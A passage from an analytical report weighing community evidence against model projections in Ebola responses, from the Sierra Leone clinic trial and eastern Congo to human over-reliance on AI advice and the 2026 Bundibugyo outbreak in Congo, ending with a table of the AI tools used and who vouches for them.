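Richards pointed out that the epidemic declined early in some of the places it had reached first, where people had the most experience of it. This fits his argument, but other efforts to control Ebola were under way in the same places. CDC cites Lofa county in Liberia as an example of control through treatment beds and community engagement together, and it is impossible to tell from the decline there how much each contributed. *Contextualizing Risk Perception and Trust in the Community-Based Response to Ebola* drew on interviews with 100 people in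 five Liberian communities, conducted about three years after the epidemic. Participants recalled avoiding treatment units until people they trusted changed their minds. Their account is believable and agrees with what leaders said in 2014, but knowing how the epidemic ended may have affected what they remembered.

### A trial that began before Ebola

A randomised trial in Sierra Leone provides firmer evidence on trust, largely by luck. Its designers wanted to improve ordinary clinics and finished their surveys in June 2013, about a year before the country's first Ebola case. *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2020) then used records from the epidemic to test whether the improvement work had made a difference.

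The trial covered 254 government clinics in four districts. The researchers grouped similar clinics in threes and assigned them at random. 84 clinics carried on as before. At 85 others, facilitators met staff and residents separately, showed each group scorecards covering topics such as child deaths and vaccination, and then brought them together to agree on what each would do better. Residents complained that nurses were rude, and nurses complained that people didn't come when they were ill. Follow-up meetings took place after one, three and nine months. The remaining 85 clinics had no community meetings but competed for awards. The best and the most improved clinic in each district received a plaque or wall clock.

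For the Ebola analysis, Christensen and colleagues used the 160 small administrative areas that contained exactly one of the trial's clinics. They counted everyone health workers recorded as a possible Ebola case between September 2014 and April 2015, including the majority who tested negative.

| Clinics in the area | Areas | Reported cases | Reported cases per area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 54 | 515 | 9.5 |
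| Community meetings | 46 | 735 | 16.0 |
| Awards | 60 | 795 | 13.3 |

The researchers estimated that the two programmes together raised reporting by 62 percent, after adjusting for the matched groups and the week. The increase was above 70 percent with community meetings. The awards alone had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance (p = 0.13), but so could the difference between the programmes. The researchers attribute the increase to greater confidence in the clinics, because both programmes had made residents more satisfied with the clinics and more likely to use them before the epidemic.

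More reports could also mean more Ebola. Christensen and colleagues argue against this partly because they found no difference in the proportion of reported cases that tests confirmed between areas with and without the programmes. The raw totals are less consistent with this, since tests confirmed 21 of the 515 reports (4 percent) in the unchanged areas and 248 of the 1,530 (16 percent) in the others. A few large chains of infection could have started near the improved clinics by chance. Two other findings support the researchers' argument. The areas with programmes were slightly farther from the first known cases, and reports of people who tested negative also rose, as expected if people were more willing to come forward. The finding on total reports is therefore more convincing than the one on confirmed cases.

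The results for deaths need similar care. About one in four reported patients died in the unchanged areas, compared with one in seven in the areas with programmes and roughly one in ten where there had been community meetings. Better care and earlier trust may have saved lives. But most reported patients did not have Ebola, so the death rate among them also depends on who decides to come in. If the meetings encouraged people with mild fevers to see a nurse, the death rate would fall even if no patient did any better.

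This trial also exposes a weakness in the CDC correction for unreported cases, in which Meltzer and colleagues multiplied reported cases by 2.5 everywhere. If a few meetings held two years earlier could raise reporting by more than half, the true factor must have varied widely between neighbouring areas. A modeller who applied one factor to all of them would see the largest outbreaks where people trusted their clinics, and might send the ambulances there. Someone who knew which clinics people avoided could have corrected the estimates, at least roughly.

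The result gives only limited support to the case for community evidence. The trial tested whether better relations with a clinic increase reporting, not whether officials make better decisions when they read interviews. The awards programme raised satisfaction without bringing residents and staff together to discuss the clinic. The effect may also depend on the setting. An early trial of community monitoring in Uganda found a large fall in child deaths, but a later one, conducted when far fewer children were dying, found weak effects.

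### Trust in eastern Congo

The government declared the Congolese epidemic on 1 August 2018. Responders had more than half a billion dollars in aid and an effective vaccine, unlike those facing the Bundibugyo strain in the epidemic that began in Congo in May 2026. Even so, the epidemic lasted 23 months and killed 2,287 people, according to an article by a group of researchers in The Conversation. They report that there were probably between 200 and 300 violent incidents connected with Ebola or the response, which residents called the Riposte.

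Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo between 1 and 16 September 2018, and about a quarter said that the outbreak wasn't real. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* reports that 61.5 percent trusted health workers and 63.3 percent would accept the vaccine. People with less trust in institutions were less likely to say they would take precautions. Responders could therefore learn early from the survey that more than a third of people might refuse the vaccine, which they couldn't have learned from case counts.

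The second survey, which covered more of North Kivu province, including its capital, Goma, found that 83 percent of respondents trusted health workers and 85 percent were willing to take the vaccine. Differences in place, timing and wording could all contribute to a gap of about 20 percentage points. A planner could have justified either 63 or 85 percent as an estimate of vaccine uptake, but would have done better to ask about the particular neighbourhood.

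A percentage also doesn't explain why people are distrustful. *On the coloniality of global public health* objects that journalists, officials and researchers turned the Harvard survey into a "narrative of mistrust" that blames the epidemic on the false beliefs of people with Ebola. Residents had other reasons to be suspicious. Armed groups had been killing civilians around Beni for years while outsiders paid little attention, and in December 2018 the electoral commission postponed the presidential vote in Beni and Butembo, citing Ebola and insecurity. Someone who concludes from this that politicians are using Ebola may be right about that, even if they are wrong about the virus.

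Some false beliefs arose without direct experience of the response. *Local perspectives on Ebola during its tenth outbreak in DR Congo*, based on interviews around the country a year into the epidemic, found that teachers, political leaders and other educated participants also believed that Ebola was a plot. Many lived in places the virus had not reached.

### When the alerts stop

Distrust and violence also damaged the data that modellers relied on, because alerts depend on people being willing to make them. *Involvement of Civil Society Organizations and Other Community Groups in the Response* describes how responders trained neighbourhood chiefs and respected elders in North Kivu and Ituri to report illnesses, deaths and new arrivals. Alerts fell after violence in Beni, where residents were fleeing and health teams could not reach some neighbourhoods. In *Epidemic Response amidst Insecurity*,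 a local official says that attacks stopped nurses from reaching patients and that patients who fled treatment centres could infect others.

Alerts can fall while an epidemic grows if people report a smaller share of cases. Suppose that in one week 100 people catch Ebola and neighbours report 60 of them. After an attack, infections rise to 130, but neighbours report only 30 percent, or 39. A modeller who knows only the reported cases will project a decline, although infections have risen by nearly a third. A phone call to a neighbourhood chief might reveal that many people have stopped reporting, although the chief couldn't say how many people were infected.

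Modelling could quantify the harm that violence did, which interviews could not. In *The cost of insecurity*, Jombart, Jarvis and colleagues (2020) estimated how much serious security incidents around Butembo added to transmission in 2019. They concluded that responders regained control there with wider vaccination around each group of cases and more work with communities. But responders introduced both measures together, so the study can't show what either would have achieved alone.

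### Mangina before and after the international response

The boldest claim for local knowledge comes from Mangina, the town in North Kivu where the epidemic was first centred. Congolese researchers traced the early chains of infection and found that residents had been isolating the sick and burying the dead in plastic bags before the international response, known as the Riposte, arrived. In their summary for The Conversation, they call these methods remarkably effective. There were 26 cases in the three months before the Riposte and 250 in the three months after it, an increase the researchers blame partly on the fear it caused, which led people to scatter.

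The two numbers don't show that the response made things worse, because an epidemic growing at a steady rate would produce almost the same pair. If cases double every four weeks, each period of 13 weeks has about 9.5 times as many as the one before:

26 × 9.5 = 247

Nothing needs to have changed when the responders arrived. Doubling every four weeks is also ordinary for Ebola. In 2014 the CDC estimated that cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone.

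The comparison has other problems. The response brought laboratories and investigators, who find cases that would otherwise go unrecorded, whereas the researchers had to reconstruct the earlier cases afterwards. International teams go where an outbreak has already grown, so cases are likely to rise after they arrive even if they help. The 250 cases also seem to cover the whole epidemic, which by then had reached Beni, a much larger place where people may not have used Mangina's methods.

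The researchers' account could still be right. Isolating patients and avoiding contact with bodies would reduce Ebola transmission wherever people did it, and patients who ran from armed escorts probably spread the virus. To separate these effects from ordinary growth, researchers could use the chains of infection they had already traced. If patients whose families isolated them before August infected fewer people than patients whose families did not, that would be good evidence that the local methods worked. To test whether the response did harm, they could compare neighbourhoods it reached on different dates and see whether transmission rose soon after it arrived in each.

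### Combining interviews with case data

Congo's response had a social science unit, the Cellule d'Analyse en Sciences Sociales, that worked beside the epidemiologists to bring epidemiological and social evidence together. Simone Carter and colleagues described its method in 2021 in *BMJ Global Health*. Researchers drew questions from the epidemiologists' data, such as why one group was reaching treatment late. They then did interviews and other fieldwork, often within days, and presented the findings to the response teams. The researchers and the teams wrote recommendations together, and the unit later checked whether anyone had carried them out.

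The order of the steps matters because the case data show interviewers where to go. In the invented outbreak, suppose the line list shows that women in one district enter isolation five days after falling ill, while men take two. The list has no column that could explain the delay, but twenty interviews might reveal that the isolation centre doesn't admit children. The health office then opens a crèche, and epidemiologists watch whether the women's delay shrinks in that district and stays the same in the next one. Without the interviews, officials might have sent the women a leaflet instead. If the interviewers had started without the line list, they might have spent the week in a district with no unusual delay.

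The Red Cross ran a larger feedback system. Volunteers took notes during home visits, and analysts sorted the comments by theme and reported them to the people running the response. People said they didn't know what was inside the opaque body bags, and some suspected burial teams had stolen organs or taken the body away. Red Cross teams began using transparent bags so that families could see their relative. The teams could not have learned from a count of refused burials that the opaque bags were a problem.

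A similar change had taken place in West Africa, where relatives were afraid of what happened inside treatment centres. *The link between the West African Ebola outbreak and health systems* cites a WHO account of Liberian centres that installed transparent walls so families could see inside, and says that this raised trust. *Contextualizing mobility during the Ebola epidemic in Liberia* describes workshops in July 2019 where researchers shared findings from Liberia's community-based response with Congolese teams. These lessons came late, because the West African epidemic had ended three years earlier and the Congolese one was already almost a year old.

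These examples document changes in practice but don't establish how many infections the changes prevented, because transparent bags and walls arrived at the same time as more beds, vaccine and staff. A randomised trial supports only one of the claims, that better relations with clinics lead more people to report. The other three rest on case studies, surveys and comparisons over time: that local burial practices ended outbreaks, that feedback made responders more effective, and that Congolese institutions would have managed better alone.

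Researchers could test some of these claims in a future epidemic. No response can interview people in every district in its first week, so some districts have to wait. If organisers chose the order at random, researchers could compare how soon patients sought care in districts where responders already had local interviews and in districts still waiting for them. They would also need to record what responders changed after reading the interviews, since interviews can't be expected to shorten delays in seeking care unless responders act on them.

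## Do people defer to predictions? The experimental evidence

Historical records rarely show whether an official would have decided differently without a projection. Experiments can test this more directly, because researchers can give two groups the same decision and change only the advice. The experiments described here concern aircraft, tumours, teachers and job candidates, so their results may not fully apply to epidemics.

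### Four effects and how to measure them

People can rely on advice too much or too little, and a single score for "trust in algorithms" would hide much of this variation. Researchers need to measure each effect separately.

| Effect | How researchers measure it | What it might look like in an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | Record people's answers, give them wrong advice, and count changes from right to wrong | An official drops a correct estimate because a model gives a lower one |
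| Missing what the system did not flag | Leave a real problem out of the system's alerts, and compare how many people notice it with and without the system | Nobody investigates deaths in a district because the software raised no alert there |
| Rejecting good advice | Give correct advice to people whose first answer was wrong, and count how many keep that answer | An official dismisses an accurate projection because last month's was wrong |
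| Accepting advice only when it fits prior beliefs | Give the same advice about people or options that participants already view differently, and compare how often they follow it | A minister accepts a projection of falling cases and disputes one of rising cases |

Automation bias covers the first two rows. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier established the idea in the 1990s, largely through simulated flying tasks. They called it an error of commission when people followed wrong advice from an automated aid, and an error of omission when people missed a problem the aid hadn't flagged. Participants with a mostly reliable aid missed events that people without one noticed.

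Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described the opposite problem in 2015 and named it algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Epidemic forecasts are often visibly wrong, so officials could plausibly develop the same aversion.

When the answer is a quantity, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

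weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official expects 100 cases, receives a projection of 300 and settles on 180. The official's estimate rose by 80, out of the 200 needed to match the projection, so the weight is 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Someone with a poor first guess should move most of the way towards a good projection, so a high weight isn't necessarily overreliance.

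### What people do with current AI tools

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reviews the evidence on recent AI systems and concludes that automation bias persists with them, including in medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The effect of effort is worrying for emergencies, where checking a projection against field reports can take days.

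The review also cites a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI for three months became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without it. If epidemiologists lost skill similarly, they might be less able to spot what a model had missed. But Bengio and colleagues describe research on such skill loss as new, and say the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

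### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

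Both cadets and members of the public usually did not follow wrong AI advice on the easier pictures, where they could check it. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of all trials with these pictures, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

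Military education might explain the cadets' better results, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Skill at the task might also explain them. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice and little chance of noticing that it is wrong. The statistical model adjusts for skill, but only with scores from five practice pictures. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets.

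The study's high rates of algorithm aversion are probably misleading. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets looking at five easy pictures each should produce about 524 trials with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI. If the AI was right in half of those trials, the 229 "rejections" are almost 90 percent of the trials with correct advice. Many of them probably came from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

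The design could not test for errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively trained and tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

### Pathologists against the clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, on a routine part of their work. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system. Both times, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent, the level needed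 for one kind of DNA test.

In 560 estimates made with the AI's help, the experts moved their estimate across the 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. These 38 new errors are about 7 percent of all the estimates, within the range of 6 to 11 percent found in earlier medical studies. The rate would be higher if it counted only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

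Yet the AI also reduced the experts' mean error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Advice can therefore improve average accuracy and still reverse more good decisions than bad ones, because a decision may depend on whether an estimate falls above or below a threshold. Estimates of the reproduction number that are close to 1 present the same problem.

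Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common. There were 19 in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, as a variant of the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

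These weights aren't obviously excessive. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable for sound, independent advice, and that people typically give about 0.3. However, the experts also moved towards the AI's bad predictions, though less than towards its good ones. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 harmful changes may be ordinary variation between two looks at the same image.

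### Teachers, stereotypes and civil servants

In an emergency, an official often has a prediction and other evidence that contradicts it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, studied this kind of conflict in three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance along with contradictory evidence. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no evidence that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

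The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong when the prediction came from a human expert as when it came from an algorithm. Averaging across all the teachers would have hidden it, because participants accepted some predictions and resisted others.

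The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal, so they can't rule out that civil servants would have behaved the same way without it.

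These results count against the idea that people find algorithms especially persuasive. They are weaker evidence against the critics of epidemic modelling, who claim that a projection with numbers outweighs a description without them, whoever presents it. That claim does not require ministers to trust software more than experts, since a minister usually hears a projection from a chief scientific adviser.

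### When only one attribute has a number

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested this claim in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. People chose between two options, such as hotels, charities or job candidates, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers showed one attribute as a number and the other in words or as a picture, and varied which attribute was numerical. People shifted towards the option that was better on the numerical attribute, an effect the researchers call quantification fixation.

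In one of the experiments, 2,000 people imagined they were managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. Employee A was more likely to advance through the ranks, and employee B was more likely to stay with the company.

| | Employee A | Employee B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of advancement | 95 percent, or "almost certain" | 80 percent, or "very good chance" |
| Likelihood of staying | 70 percent, or "likely" | 90 percent, or "highly likely" |

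The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups of about 500. Participants who saw words also saw what each phrase meant as a percentage, so everyone had the same information.

| How the group saw the two attributes | Share who promoted employee A |
|---|---|
| Both as numbers | 27.9 percent |
| Both in words | 32.7 percent |
| Advancement as a number, staying in words | 44.2 percent |
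| Advancement in words, staying as a number | 21.8 percent |

Around 30 percent of participants chose employee A when both attributes had the same format, and the small difference between the two groups who saw matching formats could be chance. The share rose to 44.2 percent when only advancement was given as a number, and fell to 21.8 percent when only staying was. Changing which attribute had the number therefore moved about 22 people in every 100 from one employee to the other.

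Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easier to compare. To test this, they asked another 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a city park, one that would do more for the community and one that was more efficient. When the scores were easy to compare, such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1 percent chose the more beneficial park if community benefit was given in numbers, and 75.0 percent did if efficiency was. When the researchers wrote the same scores in a form that was harder to compare, as 51/68 and 23/92, the advantage of having a number disappeared, and the shares were 72.7 and 78.4 percent, respectively.

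Other explanations had less support. In one experiment described in the *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"*, 77.6 percent of participants correctly saw that the differences on the two attributes were the same size, which suggests that most people did not misread the bar charts often used in place of numbers. People did not rate an attribute as more important when it came with a number. The effect also appeared when participants had to wait ten seconds before choosing and when their choice determined how much they earned, so it did not depend on careless answers.

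The effect persisted when participants saw a range instead of a single number, so putting an uncertainty range around projected cases in a briefing may not lead readers to give more weight to evidence described in words. Actual skill with numbers made no clear difference, but the effect was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, so a minister who is confident with numbers may be more susceptible than one who isn't.

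These experiments are the most direct evidence that numbers can displace qualitative information, but the qualitative information in them was very thin, with "likely" simply replacing 70 percent. A report that patients avoid isolation because nobody will feed their children contains a cause and a possible remedy, and has no numerical equivalent. People might give rich testimony like this as much weight as a projection. Chang and colleagues point to earlier research in which one victim's story aroused more empathy than statistics about many. They also suggest that people may give numbers less weight when quantifying something feels distasteful, as it might in decisions about whose lives to save.

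The experiments also presented participants with both options. They show that a number can influence how people compare options, but they don't test whether people leave a measure out of consideration when nobody has estimated its effect, as critics say they do.

### From a short task to a minister's decision

Most people in the cadet and pathology studies didn't follow wrong advice, which is evidence against the view that officials simply obey models. But in both studies participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Answering first is also a proposed remedy for overreliance, so the studies may understate how much officials defer to a projection when they haven't already formed a view.

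The cadet study's main results also come from pictures that participants could check for themselves, whereas a minister can't check a six-week projection by examining it more closely. This might make ministers more dependent on their advisers or more suspicious of them, and we can't tell which from the experiments.

Ministers also have more time than someone filling in a two-minute survey, and they have colleagues who can object. A committee might catch an error that one person would miss, but it might also entrench the error if every member has read the same slide. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research on these biases in government to take account of organisations and institutions as well as individuals.

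The experiments on quantification fixation may apply better to the civil servants who prepare briefings than to the minister who reads them, because reducing several reports to one page in an hour is quite close to the experimental task. If one report has a table of projected cases and another describes frightened families, the table is easier to compare and to fit on the page, so the minister may never see the other report.

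Selective adherence might explain why India's government welcomed a reassuring projection, and why British ministers resisted advice in September 2020 that was much like the advice they had followed in March. Both governments' political reasons for avoiding restrictions might also explain these responses. Unlike historians, experimenters can vary a person's prior beliefs while keeping the consequences the same.

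### A trial with emergency planners

A trial with emergency planners could test whether projections crowd out community evidence. Researchers would put the planners in teams of four and give every team the same two documents about a fictional outbreak. One would be a projection comparing school closure, travel restrictions and a curfew. The other would be a community report that families refuse isolation because nobody would look after their children.

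Half the teams, chosen at random, would read the projection first and list the measures they thought worth considering. They would then read the community report and agree on a plan. The other teams would do the same with the documents in reverse order. All the teams would end up with the same information, so if those that began with the projection included childcare in their plans less often, the reading order would be the reason.

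An effect of reading order wouldn't prove that numbers were responsible, because people may favour whatever they read first. Half the teams in each group should therefore get a community report that includes a number, for example that 12 of 20 families would accept isolation if the health office looked after their children. If the number made teams in both groups much more likely to choose childcare, planners probably neglect field reports partly because they lack numbers. If the number made no difference but the order did, changing the order of the agenda would help more than adding numbers to the reports.

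Some teams would also need a misleading community report, perhaps one based only on families the village head picked, with enough detail in the file for a careful reader to notice the problem. Otherwise a team could get a perfect score by believing every report. Some projections should also contain a mistake that teams can find using the community report, and some should be right when the report is wrong.

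The trial would have to be large. Suppose 60 percent of teams that began with the community report included childcare, and 40 percent of teams that began with the projection did. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 95 teams in each group, or 760 planners. They could reduce that number by giving each team several outbreaks to plan for, but planners might then guess the trial's purpose. Recruitment would be easier at national emergency exercises, which already bring many of the right people together.

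Other planners could work through the same file alone. If they neglected the community report and the teams didn't, experiments on individuals would overstate the problem for committees. If the teams neglected the report more than the individuals did, discussion would be part of the problem, and the existing experiments would understate the problem for committees.

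## Ebola in Congo in 2026: projections, AI tools and community reports

Congo declared an Ebola epidemic on 15 May 2026. It is the first large Ebola epidemic in which responders have had AI tools that can read field workers' notes, alongside models that project cases. It should therefore be a good test of whether such tools bring community reports to officials or displace those reports. But the epidemic is still under way, and most of the public evidence comes from organisations that run the response or supply the tools.

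### Six months of the epidemic

Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment, caused the outbreak. According to a UN briefing transcript (2026), the health ministry had reported more than 500 suspected cases by 19 May, but laboratories had confirmed only 30 in Congo. The virus has since reached eight provinces. Uganda had 20 cases before its outbreak ended in July, and Kenya, Nigeria and France have also had cases.

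| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 363 | 62 |
| 21 July | 2,423 | 967 |
| 15 August | more than 4,700 | more than 2,200 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 |
| 20 October | 9,704 | 4,687 |
| 29 November | 12,366 | 6,082 |

The outbreak has killed more than 6,000 people, according to the latest WHO count, reported in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic has killed more. The north-eastern province of Ituri had 89 percent of the cases in July, according to Dönmez's *WHO says Ebola outbreak in Congo tops 2,400 cases, nearly 1,000 deaths* (2026). Its share had fallen to 69 percent by mid-November, based on figures in The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026).

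From late September to late November, Congo confirmed roughly 470 new cases a week, with little change between the two months. A steady count usually means that R is close to 1, although it can also mean that teams are already confirming as many cases as they can. The national average also hides differences between areas. In mid-November, the UN, WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, said in a statement that most of the early centres, including Mongbwalu and Nizi in Ituri, were under control but that the virus was spreading to new areas (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026).

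### The CDC's twelve scenarios

CDC published its projections on 5 June in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026). Each simulation started with one person who had caught the virus from an animal and infected a random number of others, who infected others in turn. The modellers kept a simulation only if its first death came by 24 April and its total deaths reached an assumed number by 24 May. They ran simulations until they had kept 500.

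Nobody knew how many people had really died by 24 May. Congo had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so the modellers tried 50, 100 and 200. From that date, 20, 50, 70 or 95 percent of patients with symptoms went into isolation, on average two days after falling ill, and infected nobody from then on. Three death counts and four levels of isolation make twelve scenarios, each running to 22 August. These are some of the results for 50 deaths:

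| Patients isolated | R if isolated patients infected nobody | Chance of 20,000 or more cases | Chance of 4,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.01 | 65 percent | 69 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.26 | 17 percent | 22 percent |
| 70 percent | 0.75 | 1 percent | 3 percent |

The second column is a simplified calculation from the simulations' median starting R of 2.51. In it, R falls to 1 when about 60 percent of patients isolate, close to the 56 percent in the invented outbreak. The threshold in the CDC model is somewhat higher because patients can infect people in the two days before they isolate.

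With 70 percent isolation, 94 percent of simulations stayed below 10,000 cases. The two figures CDC presented to the press, this one and the 65 percent chance of a very large epidemic, both assume 50 deaths, the lowest of the three starting points. The paper's abstract gives the 65 percent figure without stating that assumption. If 200 people had died by 24 May, the chance of at least 10,000 cases was 42 percent even with 70 percent isolation.

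Other conditions became less clear as the projections reached the public, although CDC took care over them. At the press briefing transcribed in CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), Jason Asher, who heads the agency's forecasting centre, told reporters, "A scenario is not a forecast." He then said that more than 20,000 cases appeared in two out of three "scenarios", when he meant two out of three simulations within one scenario. An NPR story, republished as WKNO's *CDC report* (2026), opened with 20,000 cases and 4,000 deaths in three months and explained the isolation levels further down. It also described the key measure as isolating people after exposure, whereas in the model people were isolated after symptoms began. Isolating everyone exposed would be far harder on families, because it would confine many healthy people for up to three weeks.

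Reporters asked what share of patients were isolating at the time. Satish Pillai, who led CDC's Ebola response, said he couldn't give a percentage but believed it was at the lower end of the scenarios. As in the invented outbreak, the share was an input that had to come from outside the model. Pillai said part of the purpose was to highlight the need for "marshalling resources", and a rough answer was good enough for that.

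### Comparing the projections with the count

The projections ended on 22 August. A week earlier, AP's *Exhausted health workers in Congo struggle to keep up* (2026) reported a government count of more than 4,700 cases and 2,200 deaths. By 1 September there were 6,186 confirmed cases, so the total on 22 August was probably about 5,300. At face value, that total falls in the smallest band, below 10,000 cases. Only 15 percent of the simulations that assumed 20 percent isolation ended in that band.

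But confirmed cases are a minimum. For *A day in the life of Congo's overstretched Ebola surveillance teams* (2026), Reuters followed a doctor around clinics whose records showed unreported suspected cases, and frontline workers said patients were refusing tests. Semafor's *Misinformation fuels Ebola spread* mentions WHO's concern about "blind spots" in high-risk areas. Nobody has a good estimate of how many infections the count misses, and the comparison depends heavily on that number.

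| Share of infections confirmed | Infections by 22 August |
|---|---|
| All | about 5,300 |
| Half | about 10,600 |
| 40 percent, as CDC assumed in West Africa in 2014 | about 13,300 |
| A quarter | about 21,200 |

The same count therefore fits all three of the CDC's size bands. The outcome looks worse when measured by deaths than by cases. There were probably about 2,500 confirmed deaths by 22 August, while 90 percent of the simulations with 70 percent isolation had fewer than 2,000. Either many survivors were never tested, the virus killed a larger share of patients than the modellers assumed, or both.

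The number of deaths also limits how many patients can have gone into isolation. The joint statement of mid-November gives more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, with two-thirds of confirmed deaths in communities rather than treatment centres. About 3,600 people, or a third of all confirmed cases, therefore died in the community. Even if every other confirmed patient had isolated promptly, only 67 percent would have been isolated, and counting the patients nobody found would lower that share further, so the 70 percent scenario almost certainly did not happen over those six months.

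Something else seems to have slowed the epidemic. Confirmed cases doubled about every three weeks between 2 June and 22 August, compared with every ten days in May. R may have started lower than the CDC's median. People may also have avoided contact with the sick, which Mooring and colleagues left out of the model and listed as a limitation. Justin Lessler, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR in June that local efforts could make a difference, though he thought outbreaks of the projected size were "completely possible". Case counts cannot distinguish a change in behaviour from a lower starting R, but interviews and household surveys could help establish whether people changed their behaviour.

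### Predicting which health zone comes next

The CDC's simulated patients had no location, so responders could not use the projections to decide where to send staff. Dav Ebengo, of Congo's national biomedical research institute (INRB), and colleagues worked on that question in a study published in *Science*. They combined records of confirmed infections with anonymised phone data, travel times, access to health care and demographics, according to *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* (2026) from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance.

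People's movements in March, before anyone had recognised the outbreak, strongly predicted which health zones would later report infections, while population size alone did not. A small town on a busy road to the epidemic area could be at more risk than a city with little traffic to that area. Public data on travel times also identified zones at risk with considerable accuracy, which would help where researchers can't get phone records.

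The researchers did the analysis after the outbreak had spread. They say that running it on the day of the declaration could have gained health authorities valuable time. This is plausible because the March data already existed, but finding the right result afterwards is easier than giving a correct warning at the time. The next test would be to publish a ranking of unaffected zones and see whether it predicts where the outbreak spreads.

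Phone data can show that people travel between two places, but not whether a sick traveller will go to a clinic or hide in a cousin's house. For example, two zones might have equal traffic from Mongbwalu. In one, a nurse whom residents trust sends two patients for testing. In the other, residents have heard that nobody returns from the treatment centre, and three people die of Ebola at home without being tested. A prediction that Ebola would reach both zones would be right, but researchers would score the second as a false alarm because the study predicts reported infections. If they then adjusted the model to fit the reports, it would underestimate the risk in places where people hide the sick.

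Pierre Akilimali, one of the study's authors, calls anticipation "the one countermeasure that can be applied before the virus arrives". Building trust is another, since work at clinics before the epidemic raised reporting in the Sierra Leone trial. A ranking of zones would help with this by giving interviewers a few weeks to learn whom residents trust and what might keep them away from care. Gavi lists earlier work with communities among the ranking's possible uses.

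### The AI tools and the people who vouch for them

Responders and outside developers have described several AI or data systems used in this epidemic. Claims about these systems come from different sources and rely on different measures.

| Tool | Task | Main claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, a language model | Analyses health workers' records and helps write situation reports | One hour per report, down from a working day | A director at WHO's Africa office, which took part in the project |
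| EIOS | Scans news, social media and some local radio for signs of disease | Part of a system that cut detection time from seven days to two | A manager at WHO's Africa office |
| PDX | Combines health, climate, animal and other data into risk scores | Gave an 80 percent chance that Ebola would reach Uganda | A foundation that raises money for WHO |
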